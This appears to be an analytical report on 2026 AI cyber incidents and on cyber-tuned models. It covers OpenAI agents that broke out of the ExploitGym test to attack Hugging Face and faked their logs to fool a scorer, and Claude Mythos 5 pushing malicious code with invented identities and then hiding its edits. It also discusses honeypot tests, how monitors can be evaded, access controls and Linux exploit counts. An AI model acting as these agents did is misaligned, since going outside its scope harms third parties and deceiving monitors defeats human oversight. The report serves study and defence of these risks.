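Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) matches OpenAI's account of the main events. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran the research model and 5% ran Sol. METR also found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

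OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, but METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they believed a second check of their trajectories would disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wang and colleagues' original version of ExploitGym includes such a check, but OpenAI's didn't, so the agents could have submitted the flags instead of spending days trying to fool the check they expected.

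In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, METR classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' trajectories. These figures are rough because the aims overlapped and METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to classify the agents.

Keeping solutions off the internet would remove the incentive to break out for an agent that is looking only for answers, but not for one that is trying to learn how its work will be graded. That agent could find a use for almost any system connected with the test, and some of these agents attacked Hugging Face only on the chance of finding something useful.

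METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which suggests that not every agent was simply trying to maximize its own score. One wrote that its action would help the board but not itself. Agents that had seen a flag improperly often thought they had already lost their chance, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Training agents to collaborate may also have taught them to help other agents in general, but METR didn't investigate this.

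OpenAI and METR disagree more sharply about the records. Some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 trajectories it received, or about 7%. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs. METR saw only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Even so, 7% is a lot for anyone who relies on trajectories to decide what happened.

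The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions were to use only the assigned flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few limited what they did, and one refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

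OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's account of the cause is based on its own analysis.

### Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in a different setting, where agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access, so no model had to escape from anything. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 out-of-bounds actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

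In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

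The rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol suggest a real difference between the models. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used.

AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's in some ways. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Removing impossible tasks would therefore help but wouldn't be enough. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

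In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study that reran the situation in simulations to examine whether the model had understood what it was doing. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. AISI (2026) reported in an accompanying post that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

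A wrong belief about the test therefore can't fully excuse the behaviour. The model could recognise that an attack would do harm, but this often didn't change its behaviour while it was pursuing the task. METR saw much the same in OpenAI's agents. Neither AISI study establishes which part of Mythos 5's training produced the tendency. OpenAI's search of its old training runs is much more informative about the role of training.

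Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models had better grounds for their mistake, because an outside company had told them in its tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. A setup error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

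### Training models to respect scope

Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Clearer instructions to the model could also help. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that models compromised systems outside the ExploitGym task less than one-hundredth as often when run with the software and instructions from its coding product. That reduction depends on the right instructions being present, and OpenAI's research tests had used only brief, generic ones.

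OpenAI therefore also plans to change the models through training. In pretraining, it is adding more material about unauthorized access and harm to third parties. In reinforcement learning, it is making wider use of models that grade attempts on safety as well as success, and setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour increases. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also simulated the Hugging Face incident in training.

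A simple version of such a reward shows the difficulty. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose that an attempt earns

*R* = *S* − *λV*

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *V* is 1 if a monitor catches the agent outside its authorized scope and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. If the monitor catches a share *d* of violations, an agent that succeeds by cheating earns 1 − *dλ* on average, while one that fails honestly earns 0. Cheating stops paying only when *dλ* is greater than 1. A monitor that catches half of all violations would need a penalty of more than 2, twice the reward for success.

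Even then, training would punish only the violations the monitor catches, so it could teach the model to hide its violations. This is a realistic worry, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to deceive a scorer.

Developers could reduce the incentive to break the rules by also rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that it can't complete a task within them. If such a report earned 0.5, a penalty of just over 1 would be enough with the same monitor. But a model that earned 0.5 for giving up on any task would score higher by quitting whenever its chance of success was below 50%. Developers would have to limit the reward to tasks that really are impossible within the rules, and the ExploitGym tasks show how hard it can be to identify them.

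The boundary isn't always clear. OpenAI points out that finding an unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants. A penetration tester's job is largely to use systems in ways their owners didn't intend, so a fixed list of forbidden actions would rule out much of it. The model has to learn to work out what it is allowed to do in each new case.

### The honeypot test

OpenAI has used a honeypot test to measure whether its cyber variants stay within bounds. In security, a honeypot is a decoy that looks like a worthwhile target. The test gives a model the opportunity to go outside its permitted scope and measures how often it does. OpenAI reports these rates without deployment instructions, the standing directions that would tell the model how to behave in a product:

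| Model | Rate of going out of scope | Expected cases in 10,000 similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | None observed |

GPT-6 Cyber's rate is about one-eightieth of its predecessor's. This is more impressive because the deployment instructions were left out, so the improvement must come from the model itself. But the two variants have different base models, so scope training during cyber tuning may not explain all of the improvement. Astra, which had no cyber tuning, did at least as well as GPT-6 Cyber, so much of the improvement may have come from Astra's general training. The rate for untuned GPT-5.6 Sol would help show how much cyber tuning made the earlier model more or less likely to stay in scope.

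Astra's 0% rate may also be partly due to refusals, because a model that declines a task can't go out of scope while doing it. GPT-6 Cyber accepts far more offensive work, so its low rate is better evidence of how a model behaves during an attack.

The most serious objection is that a model may recognize the honeypot and behave well because it suspects a test. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI replayed the Mythos 5 situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Checking a model's reasoning for suspicion doesn't fully solve this problem, because Astra has greater control over what it writes in its reasoning.

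Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. A honeypot could therefore overstate how often a model would break the rules against targets it believed were real. The rule-breaking would still matter in practice, because the models in Anthropic's four incidents broke into real systems while believing they were in a simulation. A safe model therefore has to respect its scope whether or not it thinks the situation is real.

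The honeypot may also resemble the simulated breach from GPT-6 Cyber's training. If so, a low rate would show only that the model has learned to handle one kind of temptation. A better test would use kinds of temptation that never appeared in training, such as a chance to deceive a person rather than enter a computer system. OpenAI could also check whether the model recognizes tests by placing decoys in its everyday work inside the company, where they would be harder to distinguish from real opportunities.

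Even if the rates are accurate, a low rate can still produce many violations over many runs. By the pass@*k* formula, a rate of 0.07% per run gives about a 7% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs and a 50% chance in 1,000. Most ordinary runs invite violations less than a honeypot does, so the rate in normal use should be lower. But a customer may give the model harder tasks and let it work for longer, and both made OpenAI's agents more likely to leave their bounds in July.

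GPT-6 Cyber and Astra may be equally reliable, even though their measured violation rates were 0.07% and 0%. A rate of 0.07% could come from a single violation in about 1,430 runs. If OpenAI tested Astra the same number of times and saw no violations, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 0.21%, with 95% confidence.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they were not in July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, and most never joined the main message board. But a single agent set up that board, and one agent's discovery of working credentials let hundreds of others follow. At a rate of 0.07%, 20,000 runs would be expected to produce 14 violations. If the agents can communicate, the first violation could draw in many agents that would never have left their scope on their own.

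## Why cyber-tuned variants raise distinct dual-use concerns

Training a model to stay within its authorized scope offers no protection when the person who sets the scope is lying. If a customer falsely claimed to own someone else's servers, an obedient cyber-tuned variant would help attack those servers. A general model offers some protection because it refuses many such requests no matter who makes them. Developers remove much of that protection when they tune a variant for professionals, and rely instead on controlling who can use it. In April 2026, OpenAI considered its existing safeguards sufficient for broad release of its general models, but wrote that models trained to be more permissive need "more restrictive deployments".

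### What tuning changes

The best-supported difference between a cyber-tuned variant and an equally capable general model is that the variant refuses less. In OpenAI's test of advanced security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, while untuned Sol completed 2.0% even without outer screening. Someone who gets past a general model's outer screening still has to trick the model itself, perhaps repeatedly during a long attack. The variant mostly removes that second obstacle. The developer can still monitor the variant and block some of its activity, but only while it runs on servers that the developer or its partners control.

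There is less evidence that tuning makes a model more reliable at building exploits. GPT-6 Cyber did better than untuned Astra on ExploitGym but roughly tied with it on Irregular's tests of attacks on real systems. An attacker who had Astra without its refusals would therefore have a tool nearly as good as GPT-6 Cyber.

Cyber-tuned variants refuse few requests, so their safety depends mainly on who can use them. OpenAI therefore sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. Whether this restriction works depends on how often those customers misuse the model, which capability tests cannot measure.

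### How OpenAI decides who gets access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and later brought its security products together under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The programme grew quickly:

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | Automated identity checks for individuals, and more permissive models for a few organizations |
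| April | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers |
| May | Limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| June | Full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| August | Two kinds of access, Daybreak Blue for general models and Daybreak Red for tuned ones |
| September | Compulsory hardware security keys for individual accounts |

The May and June steps come from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

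In August, OpenAI listed five controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses, and legal attestations, in which customers formally confirm certain facts. Identity checks make it harder to sign up under a false name or to return under a new one after a ban. They can't establish that a particular job is legitimate, because a penetration tester whose identity has been verified may still lack permission to attack the server she names.

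OpenAI also wants to limit what the agents can do. It encourages customers who use Codex, its coding product, to turn on a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run. It also recommends keeping agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and specifying which systems they may touch. Most of this is advice, so its effect depends on whether customers follow it.

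Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In May, only about 40 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, including the 12 members of its Project Glasswing partnership, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A small group of users is easier to supervise, but it leaves out nearly everyone who maintains software.

### How access controls can fail

An attacker who can't pass the checks could take over the account of someone who has. If login requires a hardware key, a physical device held by the user, a stolen password is no longer enough. Limiting an account to approved networks would stop a thief who connects from elsewhere. Hardware keys give less protection against an attacker who controls the customer's computer and waits for the customer to log in, and network limits would not stop an attacker working through that computer. OpenAI requires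 hardware keys for individual accounts but announced no matching rule for organizations.

An insider is harder to stop, because an approved employee legitimately passes every check. Monitoring is the main defence, but a break-in that a client has paid for looks much like an unauthorized one. Telling them apart would require information about which systems the client had agreed to include, such as a list registered before the work began.

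Resale puts another company between the developer and the user. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partners, including IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and KPMG, can build its cyber models into their own products and client projects. A partner's client might never go through OpenAI's own checks, which would leave the screening to the partner. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request that arrives through a third-party platform. It said it might limit access on those platforms and for customers whose data it doesn't retain.

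Anyone who stole the tuned variant's weights could avoid all these controls by running the model privately, without identity checks or monitoring, and the developer could not switch it off. But a general model's weights would be nearly as dangerous if a skilled thief stole them. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b through further training, and OpenAI trained a version of Astra not to refuse for its biology tests. A thief with Astra's weights could try the same. Stealing the tuned variant would save the time, data and expertise this takes, which matters most if the thief is not an AI developer. The general model's weights therefore need almost as much protection as the variant's.

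### Flaws found in Linux, Firefox and Chrome

The largest published use of a tuned variant on real software is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a chain of AI agents that looked for flaws, confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote fixes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released.

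Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments. The agents built 1,169 working exploits, and 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws remained after OpenAI merged variants of the same problem. They also produced 291 demonstrations of leaked information. The agents worked on virtual machines running a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on, which makes the result more realistic than the headline scores on ExploitGym.

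These 948 flaws would let someone who already has some access to a computer take it over. That person could be a student with an ordinary account on a university server, or an attacker who has broken into one program on a company's website. The flaws would not by themselves let a stranger in.

OpenAI had run a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
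| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of model use | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per exploited flaw | about $3,090 | about $1,280 |

The October run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws and cost 2.4 times as much, so the cost per flaw fell by a factor of about 2.4. This is a fairer measure of progress than the raw count, but it may still understate the improvement, because the easiest flaws usually turn up first and the kernel had received three more months of fixes. The comparison leaves out untuned Astra, so it can't isolate the effect of cyber tuning.

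*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same figure of roughly $1,280 per flaw. An attacker who needs root on one machine needs only one of these exploits, so the cost of using the model would stop very few criminal groups. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the developer's control over access.

Slashdot reports that GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. This number isn't comparable with the 948 because it counts flaws, with no figure for how many the model could exploit.

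The V8 findings are fewer but better documented. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The first gave access to memory inside V8's sandbox, and the second allowed an escape from that sandbox but not from the browser's outer one. OpenAI's researchers confirmed both flaws and reported them to Google. OpenAI says one, CVE-2026-15903, has been fixed, but doesn't separately say whether the other has.

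### Whether repairs can keep up

According to Radar Digital's figures, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, about 6%, ten days after the Linux run began. Another 43 had fixes in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, about 545 flaws had not reached any of these stages. The Linux community had found and fixed some of the 61 independently, so not all of those fixes resulted from OpenAI's reports.

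These numbers could mean that defenders have a head start. OpenAI found the flaws before any known attacker used them, and it sent proposed fixes with its reports. In June, it had also started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects with repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged fixes at launch and more than 30 participating projects, including the Python and Go programming languages. In April, OpenAI said its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to over 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws.

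The other reading is that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, and that the growing list of known but unfixed flaws is itself a danger. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers who say they are "completely overwhelmed". Some of the reports they receive are wrong. OpenAI's June account of the initiative, *Patch the Planet*, acknowledges that AI models' many false positives add to maintainers' backlogs. Trail of Bits engineers therefore reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before they submit it. Human researchers also reviewed the Linux findings. This protects the maintainers, but reports can go out only as fast as experts can check them.

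Automatically written fixes would help only if they were good. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws, using the access their developers give approved defenders. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

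The study covered only six difficult flaws, too few to estimate how many of OpenAI's 948 Linux fixes are sound, and neither model was a cyber-tuned variant. But it identifies a weakness that automatic graders could miss. A reward for passing tests would reinforce the fragile checks along with the real repairs. A bad fix can also be worse than none, because it may lead a maintainer to close the report.

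A good fix protects users only after they install it. Most users get Linux through a distribution, a packaged version such as Ubuntu, which must then deliver the fix. In October, The Hacker News reported in *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) that Ubuntu and Red Hat's enterprise version lacked fixes for a networking flaw. Anthropic says it had exploited that flaw to run commands as root on some servers. Flaws can also become public before they are fixed. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, describes six Linux flaws that became public, one of which had a working exploit and no merged fix. The 299 flaws under public discussion could put users at similar risk if the discussions reveal enough detail.

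A case from October supports both readings. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The 21 October update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work in which PHP's maintainers prepared fixes for two flaws while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. But the security company Wiz had independently found both flaws, so Calif's discovery did not give defenders exclusive knowledge. Coordination let defenders prepare before the flaws were disclosed, but a coalition needed two months to deal with two flaws, and nobody can do the same for 948.

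Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays a report that the worst of the pressure on Linux may be over, according to Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* adds that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A good fix is more useful to a busy maintainer than another report. But Torvalds was describing the flow of changes into the kernel, which could slow while hundreds of reported flaws remain unfixed.

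The view that defenders get a head start therefore holds for projects with enough people to check and release fixes, such as Chrome. In the Linux kernel, far more flaws had been found than fixed in early November. Which view proves right in the end depends on how soon attackers can find the same flaws.

### Who should get the strongest models

An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while defenders have to confirm it, then write, test and distribute a fix. If everyone received the same model on the same day, attackers could act during this delay, which is the case for restricting access. OpenAI argues for giving advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers can use similar abilities at scale.

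Restrictions also hinder defenders. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. After the July breach, hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators, so the investigators turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test that led to the attack, so in this case the safeguards hindered the investigators more than the attacking agents.

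An access programme could approve investigators before an emergency, because a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for an application to go through. But this would mean approving many organizations that rarely need the access, and each account added is another that an attacker could steal.

Critics also argue that vetting favours large firms over volunteer maintainers. A security company can document its clients and staff, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer or contract to show. OpenAI's listed partners are mostly big companies, which lends the criticism some support. OpenAI says it aims to serve legitimate defenders "large and small" and wants objective, increasingly automated checks so that it doesn't have to decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. It also offers free security scanning to open-source projects,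 and had reached over 1,000 by April.

Free scanning and ready-made fixes probably meet most of a volunteer's needs. Sol found the critical PHP flaw without any cyber tuning, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with general models. Volunteers lose more when people dispute how serious a flaw is and only a working exploit would settle it, because they then depend on someone with better access to build one.

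Restricting access also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. Axios reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The public version had strict safeguards, and a newer version of Mythos Preview later outperformed GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated network. Still, a developer that plans for a year of exclusive access may get only a few weeks.

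### What governments have done

OpenAI says it first limited GPT-5.6, a cyber-capable model, to a few partners at the US government's request. Because GPT-5.6 is a general model, the request suggests that officials were concerned about capability itself, not only about variants trained to refuse less.

Other public bodies have mainly supplied information. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together, but an evaluation doesn't restrict who may use a model. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, cites the model's dual-use nature and reduced refusals. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence of government concern and imposes no duty on OpenAI.

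OpenAI sets the conditions for Daybreak access, so it can tighten them quickly, as it did when it required hardware keys three weeks after announcing the rule. It could loosen them just as quickly if a competitor offered customers easier access.

### Open-weight models

None of these controls apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can train away its refusals, train it on more security tasks and run it in private. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can stop distributing it but can't recall existing copies, even if a government asks.

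There are limits to how dangerous tuning can make these models. Even with OpenAI's best methods, Wallace and colleagues could not train gpt-oss-120b to match o3, a closed model. The strength of an attacker's starting model therefore matters a great deal, as does how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. AISI estimates that they trail by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, and Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench are consistent with that.

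Recorded misuse is a poor guide to this risk. A company that hosts a model can search its own records, as Anthropic did when it checked about 481 million transcripts for incidents. Nobody holds such records when a model runs on an attacker's computer, and the victim may see the break-in but not the tool behind it. A low count of attacks with open-weight models could mean that such attacks are rare, or that investigators can't recognize them. Legitimate uses are easier to document because defenders, such as Hugging Face's investigators, have no reason to hide them.

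AISI's estimate gives a rough deadline for repairs. Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws in July, so an open-weight model of similar ability could appear between November 2026 and February 2027. An equal of GPT-6 Cyber would follow between March and June. If the kernel's developers kept fixing 61 of OpenAI's flaws every ten days, they would need about five months to fix all 948:

948 / 61 × 10 ≈ 155 days

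They would finish in about March or April 2027, leaving little or no time for the fixes to reach users before an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber appeared. The pace could be faster if AI-written fixes improve, or slower if developers dealt with the easiest flaws first. A weaker model could also find some of the remaining flaws much sooner, and an attacker who is already inside a machine needs only one of them.
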